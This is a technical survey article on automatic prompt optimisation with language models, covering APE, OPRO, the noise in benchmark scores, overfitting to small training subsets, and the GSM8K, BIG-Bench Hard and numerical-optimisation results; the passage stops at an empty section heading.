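# Using a language model to optimise its own prompts, and why this works less well on smaller models

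## Prompts, scores and the two roles a model can play

A large language model is a program that takes in text, called the prompt, and continues it. When someone uses a model repeatedly for the same job, part of the prompt changes with each case (the question, the document to summarise) and part stays fixed. The instruction is the piece of fixed text that someone is trying to improve. Prompt optimisation is the search for an instruction that makes the model do the job better, without changing the model itself. People first did this by hand, but since 2022 researchers have increasingly given the work to language models. A model proposes instructions, and a program scores each one on questions with known answers and uses the scores to choose which to keep. In many methods, the scores also affect what the model proposes next.

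The early successes came from some of the largest models of their day. When researchers tried the same approach with much smaller models, the gains often shrank or vanished. This is hard to explain partly because a model can play two roles, writing instructions and following them, and being small may hurt its performance differently in each.

### How much wording matters

Much of the research uses GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics word problems with 7,473 training questions and 1,319 test questions. In a typical problem, Beatrix has 30 books, Alannah has 20 more than Beatrix, Queen has a fifth more than Alannah, and the task is to find how many the three have together. The answer is 140. Every answer in the set is a number, which makes grading easy.

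Language models of 2022 did badly on such problems when they had to answer straight away. Chain-of-thought prompting gets the model to write out intermediate steps first. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) introduced the few-shot form, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples with their working. The zero-shot form has no examples. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), Kojima, Gu and colleagues put "Let's think step by step" at the start of the model's answer, and the accuracy of OpenAI's InstructGPT on GSM8K rose from 10.4% to 40.7%. With eight worked examples in the prompt, accuracy was 48.7%.

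One short sentence added thirty points, and another might add more, but nobody can tell which by reading them. An example comes from OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting), the Google DeepMind method that made this approach well known. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave the GSM8K test to Google's PaLM 2-L and varied only the opening words of the answer. "Let's think step by step." scored 71.8%, and "Let's solve the problem together." scored 60.5%. "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step." combines the two, yet it scored 49.4%, lower than either.

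Other researchers have found swings as large or larger. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, cites a gap of up to 76 points between prompt formats that differ only in details such as separators, capital letters and spacing. For the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2, scores on the best and worst prompts differed by 45 points, and scores varied slightly more across prompts than they did for the 7-billion-parameter version. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports shifts of 30 points from changing only the separator between examples.

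Some of this variation comes from bad grading, though. A rigid grader marks a correct answer wrong if it comes in an unexpected form, and the phrasing of the prompt affects the form. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 phrasings on seven models. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the phrasings under the usual automatic scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged the answers, the standard deviation fell to half a point. On a mathematics benchmark whose automatic grader could recognise equivalent answers, phrasing made little difference under either method.

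The GSM8K example still stands, but this suggests that it is an extreme one, and Yang and colleagues' own figures support that reading. Their PaLM 2-L was a pre-trained model without instruction tuning, the further training that gets a model to follow directions. Its accuracy ranged from 34.0% to 71.8% across four baseline instructions, one of them empty. With the same four instructions, text-bison, a related model that did have instruction tuning, ranged only from 56.8% to 65.6%. Instruction tuning alone would probably have produced some of the improvement that early prompt optimisers found.

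Wording still matters for single questions. When Hua and colleagues had people check the answers, correctness was the same under all 12 phrasings for only 73% of the questions. Sadrieh, working with four models, attributes 54% of the variation on individual examples to the interaction between phrasing and example. If a phrasing corrects the answer to one question but makes another answer wrong, the average score, which prompt optimisation tries to raise, barely changes.

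### The search problem

Write p for the instruction, x for a question, y for its reference answer and M for the model that has to do the task, so that M(p, x) is the model's answer to x under p. A function m compares that answer with y and returns a score. On GSM8K the score is 1 if the numbers match and 0 if they do not. The aim is to find the p that maximises

E[ m(y, M(p, x)) ]

where E is the expected value, the average over all the questions of that kind. Mayilvaghanan, Nathan and Kumar (2025), in *PROPEL*, state the problem in nearly these terms, and let p range over all coherent text. In practice the search has to make do with a training set of n questions, and with the average score on those:

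(1/n) × [ m(y₁, M(p, x₁)) + … + m(yₙ, M(p, xₙ)) ]

With access to a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), one can compute gradients, which show how to change the input slightly to raise the score. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Black-Box Prompt Optimization* (2025) calls such methods white-box. They don't work for closed models such as GPT-4o, which outsiders can use only by sending text and receiving text back. Gradients are also hard to apply to words, because there is nothing halfway between one word and the next. The alternative is black-box search, in which one tries an instruction, notes the score and tries another.

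An instruction's training accuracy is the share of training questions the model answers correctly when given that instruction. Test accuracy is the same share on questions not used in the search. The distinction matters because a search that tries hundreds of instructions and keeps the top scorer tends to keep one that scored well partly by luck. Yang and colleagues scored their GSM8K instructions on 3.5% of the training set, which is about 260 questions. With a sample that size, the standard error is nearly 3 percentage points for an instruction whose true accuracy is 70%.

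BIG-Bench Hard, their other main benchmark, is noisier still. It has 23 difficult tasks, on subjects including humorous edits of film titles and the hours when a person could have visited a place, with up to 250 examples per task. Yang and colleagues used a fifth of each task's examples for the search, or 50 at most, which gives a standard error of more than 6 points at the same accuracy. A gap of two or three points in training accuracy on one of these tasks is therefore very weak evidence that one instruction is better than another.

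Some researchers hold back a third set of questions to limit the damage. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the training examples to find failures and a separate validation set to choose among the rewritten prompts. It uses the test set only once, at the end.

### Who does what

The optimiser model writes new instructions, and the target model carries out the task using them. Yang and colleagues call the target the scorer, which is a little misleading because it only answers questions, and a mechanical comparison with the answer key produces the score. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues call the target the responder.

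Many tasks have no exact answer key. Two good summaries of the same meeting, for example, may share few words. For these tasks, a judge model can grade the target's answers, criticise them, or both. The judge in PROPEL compares each response with a reference response, scores it from 1 to 5 and explains its faults. A judge adds another source of error, because an optimiser that works from bad grades will improve the wrong thing.

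One model can fill several of these roles. In self-optimisation, the same model, or a copy of it, is both optimiser and target. The main experiment in *Revisiting OPRO* (Zhang, Yuan and Avestimehr, 2024) uses two separate copies of each model in this way. A variant of PROPEL has one model answer, judge and optimise. Self-optimisation appeals to people who run a small model to save money or because their data must stay in-house, since it doesn't require a larger model.

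In self-optimisation, the same model is both optimiser and target, so a poor result is hard to interpret. If a small model ends up with an instruction no better than the one it started from, it may have failed as optimiser because it could not use the scores or could not write a useful instruction. The instructions may have been fine, but the model did not follow them as target. Or its answers may have been so poor under every instruction that the scores held almost no information to learn from. A single disappointing accuracy figure is consistent with all of these explanations, and separating them takes experiments that replace the model in one role and keep the same model in the other.

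Size here means the number of parameters, or weights. A small model has up to about 13 billion, though usage varies. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues call 1 to 3 billion small and 7 to 8 billion medium-sized, while Zhang and colleagues put even a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 in their small-scale group. The count is only a rough guide to ability, because a newer design can make up for most of a tenfold difference in size. With the prompt "Let's think step by step", Zhang and colleagues measured 37.5% on GSM8K for Mistral 7B, against 32.8% for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 39.4% for the 70-billion one.

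Larger models do not always gain more from prompt optimisation. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Black-Box Prompt Optimization* tested three black-box methods on large models and found only limited improvements, which got smaller as the models grew. This may be because a strong target model already does well with a plain instruction. Small models may therefore have the most to gain from better prompts as targets, but be the least able to write them as optimisers.

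### From APE to the present

The first widely known method of this family was APE (Automatic Prompt Engineer), introduced in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022). APE gives a language model a few inputs with their correct outputs and asks it to infer the instruction behind them, generating 50 candidates by default. It then tests each candidate with the target model on a small random part of the training set, drops the weak ones, tests the rest on more questions, and keeps the highest scorer. Zhou and colleagues also tried scoring candidates by the probability the target model assigned to the correct answer, hoping for a finer signal, but accuracy predicted test performance better.

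With InstructGPT, the winning instructions matched or beat human-written ones on each of 24 simple language tasks. Their average score, leaving out the best and worst quarters of results, was 0.810, compared with 0.749 for the human-written instructions.

Zhou and colleagues then used APE to improve on the chain-of-thought sentence "Let's think step by step". They collected the solutions InstructGPT wrote with that sentence, kept those with correct answers, and searched for an opening that made them most likely. The result began "Let's work this out in a step by step way" and added a phrase about being sure of the right answer. It raised InstructGPT's score on GSM8K from 40.7% to 43.0%, a gain small enough that it could be due to chance on a test of 1,319 questions. An instruction that suits one model can also be a poor choice for another. Yang and colleagues later found that the new sentence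 scored 58.8% on PaLM 2-L, thirteen points below "Let's think step by step".

In an early test of model size, Zhou and colleagues used APE to have eight OpenAI models write 250 instructions each. The larger models generally wrote better instructions, as did those trained to follow instructions. But the small models also wrote some good ones, which the selection step could find if there were enough candidates and the scores were good enough. This reduced the large models' advantage as proposers, although Zhou and colleagues still judged them more cost-effective, even at a higher price per word.

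APE could also run in rounds, with the model writing variations on the best candidates so far. This helped little, because the quality of the pool levelled off after about three rounds and the top instruction tended to stay the same, so Zhou and colleagues left the option off by default. A request for variations includes no information about what was wrong with the old instruction or which earlier changes had helped. The two best-known methods of the following year each added some of this information. *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (Pryzant, Iter and colleagues, 2023) introduced ProTeGi, which had a model criticise an instruction's errors in words and then edit the instruction to fix them. OPRO gave the optimiser a trajectory, the record of past instructions with their scores, and asked for a new instruction that would score higher.

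In 2026 such optimisers often work on the prompts of models that grade other models' output. In *Bi-Level Prompt Optimization for Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Pan, Kan and colleagues at Meta (2026) had OpenAI's o3 rewrite the prompts that three openly available models use to rate images. *PromptOps* (2026) describes a system that keeps revising a grading prompt as feedback accumulates, and notes that GEPA, a newer optimiser that learns from written feedback, is included in the software frameworks DSPy and DeepEval.

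## How OPRO works, step by step

OPRO repeats a short cycle. A program assembles a meta-prompt, and the optimiser model reads it and writes up to eight new instructions. The target model then answers a fixed set of questions under each instruction, and the program adds the instructions and their scores to the trajectory. The next cycle starts from this longer trajectory. Yang and colleagues repeat the cycle up to 200 times, stopping earlier if the optimiser cannot find a better instruction.

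### One step of the loop

In outline, with their default settings for GSM8K:

```
S ← a random 3.5% of the training questions, fixed for the whole run
H ← { (seed instruction, its accuracy on S) }

repeat up to 200 times:
    best ← the 20 highest-scoring pairs in H, lowest score first
    ex   ← 3 training examples, drawn afresh
    meta ← best + ex + directions
    do 8 times:
        p ← optimiser(meta)                        temperature 1.0
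        a ← accuracy of target on S, given p       temperature 0
        add (p, a) to H

return the highest-scoring instructions in H
```

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The target model runs at temperature 0, where it always picks the most likely next word, so an instruction should get the same score each time. The optimiser model runs at 1.0 and samples each word from its predicted probabilities, so one meta-prompt can produce eight different instructions.

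Yang and colleagues' sample meta-prompt for GSM8K opens with a note that higher scores mean better quality. The trajectory follows, starting with "Let's figure it out!" (score 61) and "Let's solve the problem." (score 63) and ending with the strongest instruction. The scores are training accuracies rounded to whole numbers.

The task examples follow the trajectory. One is the problem about the books of Alannah, Beatrix and Queen, with a placeholder where the instruction will go and 140 as the correct output. The meta-prompt ends with directions to write a new text that differs from the old ones and scores as high as possible, and to put it in square brackets so that the program can separate the instruction from the rest of the model's output. The meta-prompt contains no information about which questions an instruction failed on or what the wrong answers were.

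Yang and colleagues worded the optimiser's prompt to suit the model. The version for OpenAI's GPT models adds that the instruction should be concise and apply to all the problems shown. The version for PaLM 2-L without instruction tuning gives almost no directions, because such a model continues text and does not reliably follow them. It has one line about the task and then a list of phrases with their "precision", from "A dime" at 4 up to "Solutions:" at 20, a pattern the model can extend.

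Even strong models do not always follow their instructions. In Yang and colleagues' tests on numerical problems, optimisers sometimes repeated a solution already in the list, in some cases right after writing that they would give a different one.

### Where the instruction goes

OPRO can insert an instruction before the question, after the question, or at the start of the target model's answer. Yang and colleagues used the first two positions with text-bison, which was instruction-tuned, and the third with a version of PaLM 2-L that was not.

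This is because a model without instruction tuning has learned to continue text. When the prompt is laid out as questions and answers, the model may continue as if an instruction placed before the question were not there. Opening words in the answer have a stronger effect because the text that follows has to fit them. For example, the most likely continuation of "Let's do the math!" is some mathematics.

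An instruction's position also affects its style. Instructions placed at the start of an answer read like the beginning of a reply. For example, one for a film recommendation task begins "Based on your input, I have analyzed the given movies". Instructions placed before the question read more like orders, such as "Solve the following problems using the given information." The optimiser has to infer the right style from the placeholder in the task examples.

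### What takes the place of a gradient

OPRO's optimiser has no gradient to show how to change an instruction, only a list of instructions and their scores. To do better than guessing, it has to identify what the high-scoring instructions share that the low-scoring ones lack, then write a new instruction with more of it. Yang and colleagues see this as an advantage because nobody has to define how the instruction should change at each step.

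Early in the GSM8K run, for example, the optimiser's prompt would have included "Let's think carefully about the problem and solve it together.", which scored 63, "Let's break it down!", which scored 71, and "Let's calculate our way to the solution!", which scored 74. A person might guess from these that the sentence should be brisk and promise some calculation. The next instruction, "Let's do the math!", fits that guess, but the best one, found a hundred steps later, does not. We can't tell from the published run whether the model inferred anything similar.

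This is a difficult task for the optimiser. A model that missed the pattern could still write plausible instructions by paraphrasing the last few entries and ignoring their scores. The loop would still run and keep the highest-scoring instructions, but the search would be close to random sampling with a filter, much like APE.

The optimiser also has to balance exploitation, which means making small changes to instructions that already score well, with exploration, which means trying quite different instructions in case a better kind exists. Yang and colleagues set this balance with temperature, since a low temperature favours small changes and a high one favours bolder changes.

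OPRO generates eight proposals per step mainly for stability. As the PaLM 2-L scores for variants of "Let's think step by step" showed, a good idea can score badly because of its exact wording, so a single attempt is a poor test of the idea. Early on, the trajectory also consists mostly of weak instructions, which can lead the optimiser to propose another weak one. Making several attempts raises the chance that at least one avoids this. But the optimiser can't use the scores from one step until the next. A total of 1,600 instructions allows 200 steps of eight or 400 steps of four, and the smaller batches give the optimiser twice as many chances to use new scores.

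### The published GSM8K run

In the best-known run, PaLM 2-L without instruction tuning was the target and the instruction-tuned version was the optimiser. The seed instruction was "Let's solve the problem". Yang and colleagues list these instructions along the way:

| Step | Instruction | Training accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Let's solve the problem | 60.5 |
| 2 | Let's think carefully about the problem and solve it together. | 63.2 |
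| 4 | Let's break it down! | 71.3 |
| 5 | Let's calculate our way to the solution! | 73.9 |
| 6 | Let's do the math! | 78.2 |
| 107 | Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step. | 80.2 |

Nearly all of the improvement came in the first six steps, from at most 48 instructions. The next 101 steps produced up to 808 more and added two points. The run with text-bison as the target followed a similar pattern. Training accuracy rose from 57.1% with an empty instruction to 67.0% at step 4 and 70.1% at step 29. The step 29 instruction was a rambling paragraph that said diagrams might or might not be used.

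Each point on the published curve for the main run shows the average score of the eight instructions proposed in one step, not the best score so far. Jumps in this average tend to come several steps after the discovery that caused them. A much better instruction starts out as one of 20 entries in the meta-prompt. The optimiser writes variations on it, and the good ones replace the weakest entries until the meta-prompt contains only strong examples. All eight proposals then improve together, and the average rises sharply. The spread among the eight scores also tends to shrink as the run goes on.

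PaLM 2-L without instruction tuning could also serve as both optimiser and scorer, making this an early case of self-optimisation, though with a large model. It started from an empty instruction, which scored 32.2%, and "The answer is", which scored 33.3%. By step 13 it had found "Let's do it:", which scored 75.1%.

### What a run costs

*From Monolithic to Modular*, a 2026 paper on optimising prompts in segments, puts the cost of an OPRO run at

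T × (K × N + K × c)

where T is the number of steps, K the number of instructions per step, N the number of questions used to score each one, and c the cost of writing one. For GSM8K, T is 200 and K is 8, and 3.5% of 7,473 questions makes N about 261. A full run therefore produces 1,600 instructions and needs up to about 418,000 answers from the target model. Scoring every instruction on the whole training set would take nearly 12 million.

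Only 1,600 of the calls go to the optimiser model. Its prompts are longer, but using a large optimiser with a small target may still add little to the total cost, while a large target is expensive with any optimiser.

The GSM8K run produced the prompt "Let's do the math!" after about 12,500 calls to the target model. The last two points of training accuracy took roughly 211,000 more calls. Yang and colleagues warn users of their code about "unexpectedly large costs" and suggest starting with fewer questions or fewer steps.

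Later work has tried to reduce the number of evaluations. *CAPO* (2025) describes an optimiser that drops weak candidates before they have been tested on every question, which avoided 44% of evaluations on average. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, allowed OPRO 250 calls to the target model per run, fewer than Yang and colleagues used to score a single GSM8K instruction. Across seven benchmarks and five target models of 8 to 120 billion parameters, the average score still rose from 59.0% to 61.5%, although OPRO returned the seed instruction unchanged in 25 of the 105 runs. The optimiser was GLM-5, a strong recent model, so the result is weak evidence about small optimisers.

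### How noisy the scores are

The trajectory is only as good as the scores in it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formula for the standard error of an accuracy p measured on n questions:

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The standard errors given earlier come from this formula. At 70% accuracy, they are 2.8 points on GSM8K and 6.5 points on most BIG-Bench Hard tasks. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction.

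Running the target at temperature 0 makes the score repeatable but not more accurate. Miller gives the example of a true/false test in which the model's chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. With one sampled answer per question, the variance of the scores is 1/4, of which 1/6 comes from chance in the answers and 1/12 from differences between questions. At temperature 0, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong. The variance is still 1/4, but all of it now comes from which questions are in the sample.

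Reusing the same questions helps with comparisons. If each instruction had its own random sample of 261 questions, one might score higher because it drew easier ones, and the standard error of the difference between two instructions would be about 4.0 points. When both answer the same questions, an easy set raises both scores and much of the luck cancels out. For two instructions A and B,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

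and the covariance is positive as long as the two mostly agree on which questions are hard. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared large numbers of model pairs and found that the standard error of such a paired difference is usually about the same as that of a single score. If this carries over to pairs of instructions, it would be 2.8 points on GSM8K. Liu and colleagues also keep one set of questions for the whole run in their own optimiser, and found that this was worth 1.4 points.

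By that standard, the rise from 60.5% to 78.2% in the GSM8K run is far too large to be luck. The two-point difference between "Let's do the math!" and "Take a deep breath…" could be luck, since it amounts to about five questions out of 261, and so could the gap between 61 and 63 in the sample meta-prompt. Late in a run, when all 20 instructions may score within a few points of each other, much of the ranking the optimiser learns from could be noise.

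### Why a fixed subset invites overfitting

An instruction that happens to suit the 261 questions gets a score that is too high. Measuring it again won't correct the score, because the questions are the same and the temperature is 0. The instruction stays near the end of the list, and the optimiser keeps writing similar ones. Wang notes that repeated tests on the same questions cannot reveal such errors.

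The top-scoring prompt is often a lucky one, so its score tends to overestimate how well it works. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) shows that this overestimate grows when most proposals are harmful and the loop accepts only those that appear to help. This can happen without any change to the model's weights. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) makes the same point about people who try several prompts on one labelled dataset and report the best score.

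For a rough idea of how large the effect could be, suppose all 1,600 instructions in a run had a true accuracy of 70%, and their scores were correlated as much as Wang's rule of thumb implies. The luckiest instruction would then score around 77% on 261 questions, or 85% on 50. The effect should be smaller in real runs, because many proposals are near-copies.

Yang and colleagues report gaps of this size in their own results. On BIG-Bench Hard, training accuracy was often 5 to 20 points higher than test accuracy, and on a causal judgement task training accuracy was 84.8% while test accuracy was 58.0%. For a task that involves tracking objects as people swap them, the search settled on a text that begins "Claire has the blue ball", which looks like the answer to one puzzle. Compared with an empty instruction, this text raised PaLM 2-L's training accuracy from 14.0% to 32.0% but lowered its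 test accuracy from 23.5% to 16.5%.

"Large Language Models as Optimizers" argues that overfitting does little harm if all instructions overfit to a similar degree, because the instruction that scores best on the training questions will still be the best on other questions. In two experiments with a separate validation set, validation accuracy rose and fell with training accuracy over the run. But those curves are averages over many instructions, so they support the general direction of the search but are much weaker evidence that the top-scoring instruction is better than the runner-up.

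The GSM8K test figures may have some of the same bias, because Yang and colleagues' tables list the instruction with the highest test accuracy for each pair of models. The bias should be much smaller with 1,319 test questions.

To reduce overfitting, Yang and colleagues suggest using more training questions and fewer steps. More questions may help only a little, though. In *Submodular Evaluation Subset Selection in Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Nian, Peng and colleagues (2026) reran OPRO with newer models and random subsets containing 1% or 3.5% of the question pool. On GSM8K, the seed instruction had a test accuracy of 82.9%, which OPRO raised to 88.7% with the smaller subset and 89.6% with the larger. Choosing the 1% to cover the variety of the questions, instead of at random, raised accuracy to 91.9%. On MATH, a harder set of mathematics problems, the seed scored 73.2%, and OPRO reached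 74.1% with the smaller random subset and 73.3% with the larger. The larger subset gave no advantage there, and OPRO barely improved on the seed.

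## The first experiments: numerical problems and reasoning benchmarks

Nobody knows the best possible instruction for GSM8K, so we can't tell how close an OPRO run comes to it. Yang and colleagues also tried OPRO on fitting a straight line to points and finding the shortest route through a set of cities, two problems where a conventional program can compute the best answer. In both, the meta-prompt held earlier attempts and their scores, just as it holds earlier instructions and their scores in prompt optimisation.

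### Lines and routes

For the line, Yang and colleagues chose a slope w and an intercept b and generated 50 points from

y = wx + b + ε

where x runs from 1 to 50 and ε is random noise. The optimiser had to find w and b. It saw up to 20 earlier pairs with the error each produced, but not the formula for the error, because a model that has the formula can often calculate the answer directly. Each run began with five random pairs, with both numbers between 10 and 20. The optimisers were text-bison and OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-4, with five runs per setting.

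When the true values lay inside the starting range, the models took between 4 and 13 steps on average. For w = 15 and b = 14, gpt-4 tried 17 different pairs and text-bison tried 40, both far fewer than the 121 pairs of whole numbers in the range. The models were clearly using the scores. For example, if the error had fallen as the pairs went from (8, 7) to (8, 6) to (8, 5), gpt-4 was the most likely of the three models to propose (8, 4).

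Values outside the range were harder to find. For w = 36 and b = −1, the averages were 36 to 50 steps. Distance is one reason, but the shape of the problem probably matters too. If a guess is off by Δw and Δb, the sum of squared errors over the 50 points, ignoring the noise, is

42,925 Δw² + 2,550 Δw Δb + 50 Δb²

Suppose the slope is 1 too low and the intercept 25 too high, which gives an error of 10,425. Correcting the slope alone raises the error to 31,250, and lowering the intercept by 1 raises it to 10,525, even though both changes go in the right direction. To get closer to the true values and reduce the error, the optimiser has to raise the slope by 1 and lower the intercept by at least 11 in the same step. Yang and colleagues describe runs that got stuck in this way. This happens when one true value lies above the starting range and the other below it, as in both of their most distant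 settings.

The optimisers failed in a similar way on the Rosenbrock function, a standard test whose lowest point lies in a long curved valley. In the version tested, that point was (20, 400). The optimisers often jumped to around (0, 0), where the value is much lower than at the start, and then failed to follow the valley to the lowest point.

The route problem is the travelling salesman problem, in which the goal is to find the shortest tour that visits every city and returns to the start. Each search began with five random tours. The gap is (L − L*) / L*, where L is the length of the tour found and L* is the length of the shortest tour. The table gives the average gap in per cent over five sets of cities of each size. It also includes two simple methods that use no language model. Nearest neighbour always goes to the closest unvisited city, and farthest insertion repeatedly adds the city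 that would lengthen the tour most, even when inserted at its best position.

| Cities | Nearest neighbour | Farthest insertion | text-bison | gpt-3.5-turbo | gpt-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.0 | 3.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 15 | 9.4 | 1.2 | 4.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 16.0 | 0.2 | 30.4 | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| 50 | 19.7 | 9.8 | 219.8 | 133.0 | 11.0 |

All three models solved every 10-city case, so they would have seemed about equally good if only that size had been tested. However, gpt-4 needed about 10 steps and the others more than 40. At 50 cities, no model found the best tour. The tours from text-bison were more than three times as long as the best ones, only a modest improvement on random tours, which are about four and a half times as long.

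gpt-4 may not have won by reading the trajectory better, because the prompt listed the cities' coordinates and a model could use them to plan a reasonable tour while ignoring the earlier attempts. The regression test is better evidence because the formula was hidden, and there the models were much closer. gpt-4 tried the fewest different pairs in all seven settings, but text-bison needed fewer steps than gpt-4 in five of them.

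Neither test shows that a model can improve a prompt. If the error falls as b falls, the model can try a smaller b next, but prompts have no numerical order to guide the next attempt. The error of a line can also be calculated exactly, whereas the measured accuracy of a prompt depends on which questions are in the sample.

### Newer models as numerical optimisers

Much stronger models still have trouble with this kind of search. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (Redko, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) tested gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, giving them only the limits of the search area and the results of their earlier proposals. Each model had 50 trials per problem. The paper mainly compared them with CMA-ES, a conventional method that samples a group of points, then uses the results to move and reshape the region it samples from.

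The language models beat CMA-ES on an average of 82 out of 100 two-dimensional functions with many low points. They beat it on only 40 of 100 problems based on physical systems, where the best point is isolated, and on 13 of 48 standard problems with five dimensions. Redko and colleagues attribute these results to greed, meaning that the models search close to the best point so far. In one test, they gave the models ten random points and asked for five more. The next proposal was always close to the best of the ten, even when the prompt told the model to act as a Bayesian optimiser, which deliberately explores uncertain areas.

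A greedy optimiser in OPRO would mostly write variations on its best instruction. This could explain why nearly all of the gain in the GSM8K run described earlier came in the first six steps, but nobody has shown that it does.

Guo and Bereyhi (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers*, gave models more help by describing the problem and its structure in the prompt. The tasks included dividing a power budget among radio channels. The models often chose the right approach but made arithmetic mistakes, exceeded the budget or returned a list of the wrong length. They became less reliable as the number of variables grew. Feedback that named the mistake let them handle larger problems, though some errors persisted. Numerical tests may therefore understate how well a model can optimise text, where such mistakes matter less. *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models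 for Evolutionary Optimization* (2025) also reports that language models do better on symbolic and language-based problems than on continuous numerical ones.

*What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, from a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to GPT-4o, on eight tasks. These included planning tours of 30 and 60 cities and rewriting instructions for summarisation and text simplification. GPT-4o mini was always the target model for the rewritten instructions. The optimisation loop selects good earlier solutions and asks the optimiser for new versions, so it is similar to OPRO but not identical.

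Models that solved the tasks better without any search usually ended up with better results, but initial ability explained only part of the difference. On the 60-city problem, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the 7-billion-parameter Mistral started at about the same level. Gemini then improved steadily, while Mistral kept producing new kinds of tour that were no shorter. Across the tasks, how often a model beat its own best result explained about twice as much of the variation in final results as its initial ability did. This finding is of limited use, because a run that keeps beating its own record will nearly always finish with a good result. The comparison between Gemini and Mistral is more useful, since it suggests that a small model can match a large one at solving a problem once and still be worse at improving the solution.

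### GSM8K

On GSM8K, Yang and colleagues used two target models: PaLM 2-L without instruction tuning and the instruction-tuned text-bison. The table gives the test accuracy, in per cent, of the top instruction from each optimiser.

| Optimiser model | Target: PaLM 2-L | Target: text-bison |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-L, instruction-tuned | 80.2 | 64.4 |
| PaLM 2-L, not instruction-tuned | 79.9 | – |
| text-bison | – | 68.5 |
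| gpt-3.5-turbo | 78.5 | 66.5 |
| gpt-4 | 74.5 | 62.7 |
| Best baseline | 71.8 | 65.6 |

For PaLM 2-L, the best baseline was "Let's think step by step", and all four optimisers beat it. For text-bison, the best baseline was the longer sentence that APE had found automatically, and two of the four optimisers ended with lower scores.

With 1,319 test questions, the standard error of the difference in accuracy between two instructions is about 1.8 points if one treats their scores as independent. The 8.4-point gain for PaLM 2-L is far too large to be chance. The 2.9-point gain for text-bison is only about 1.6 standard errors, so it could be chance, and it is inflated because OPRO's instructions were chosen by test accuracy. The evidence that OPRO helps on GSM8K therefore comes mostly from PaLM 2-L, which had no instruction tuning.

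Surprisingly, gpt-4's instructions scored lowest with both target models, although gpt-4 was by far the best at the travelling salesman problem. The best optimiser for text-bison was text-bison itself. When PaLM 2-L without instruction tuning optimised its own instructions, it came within 0.3 points of the top result with the instruction "Break this down."

One possible explanation is that a model is good at predicting which phrases will work well on it. The GPT models also wrote longer, more elaborate instructions, which may not have suited the targets. But the optimisers received different meta-prompts, and the table shows one selected instruction per pair, so I wouldn't read much into differences of a few points.

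### BIG-Bench Hard

On BIG-Bench Hard, the search started from an empty instruction, with instruction-tuned PaLM 2-L as the optimiser. Yang and colleagues report that OPRO's instructions beat "Let's think step by step" by more than 5 points on 19 of the 23 tasks with PaLM 2-L as the target, and on 15 with text-bison.

These counts include the training questions, which the search had used to choose the instructions. The published per-task results make stricter comparisons possible:

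| Tasks with a gain of more than 5 points | PaLM 2-L | text-bison |
|---|---|---|
| Over "Let's think step by step", all questions | 19 | 15 |
| Over "Let's think step by step", test questions only | 17 | 10 |
| Over the best of three baselines, test questions only | 13 | 6 |

The three baselines are "Let's think step by step", APE's sentence and an empty prompt. The last row sets a harsh standard, because it uses the best baseline for each task, chosen after the results are known. Most tasks have only 200 test questions, so a difference of 5 points is little more than one standard error. The averages over the 23 tasks are more reliable. With PaLM 2-L, average test accuracy was 73.2% for OPRO, 58.2% for "Let's think step by step" and 54.9% for an empty prompt. With text-bison, the figures were 60.8%, 50.4% and 52.6%. OPRO clearly helped both models, and again it helped PaLM 2-L more.

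Some of the largest gains are large because the baseline was bad. On a task that asks what a pronoun refers to, text-bison scored 73.0% on the test questions with OPRO's instruction, 68.5% with no instruction, and 6.0% with "Let's think step by step". Guessing would score well above 6% on a multiple-choice task, so "Let's think step by step" probably led the model to answer in a form that the grader rejected.

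This still happens with much newer models. *PrefPO* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 9.2% on BIG-Bench Hard's object-counting task, and attributes the low score to the format of the answers. GPT-5 averaged 75.0% over nine tasks. A perfect counting score would have raised that average to about 85%, so a prompt that fixed only the format could add about ten points, which could be mistaken for better reasoning.

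OPRO could also miss much better instructions. On a task about logical fallacies, text-bison reached a test accuracy of 82.5% with APE's sentence and 53.0% with OPRO's instruction. OPRO's text about Claire and the blue ball lowered PaLM 2-L's accuracy to 16.5% on the task with swapped objects, while the model scored 61.5% with "Let's think step by step".

Some of the successful instructions are strange. For questions about a table of penguins, OPRO produced "Here is my new text:", which looks like the optimiser's introduction to its own answer. PaLM 2-L scored 71.8% with it and 69.2% with an empty prompt. For true-or-false logic, text-bison's score rose from 68.5% to 87.0% with "Not (not False) and not not False is False". This may have shown the model what form the answer should take, although it isn't an instruction in the usual sense.

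The choice of optimiser mattered more when the target model was text-bison than when it was PaLM 2-L. On film recommendations, over all questions, text-bison scored 91.6% with an instruction from PaLM 2-L and 70.8% with one from gpt-3.5-turbo. PaLM 2-L scored between 88.0% and 90.8% with instructions from three optimisers.

### Overfitting and transfer

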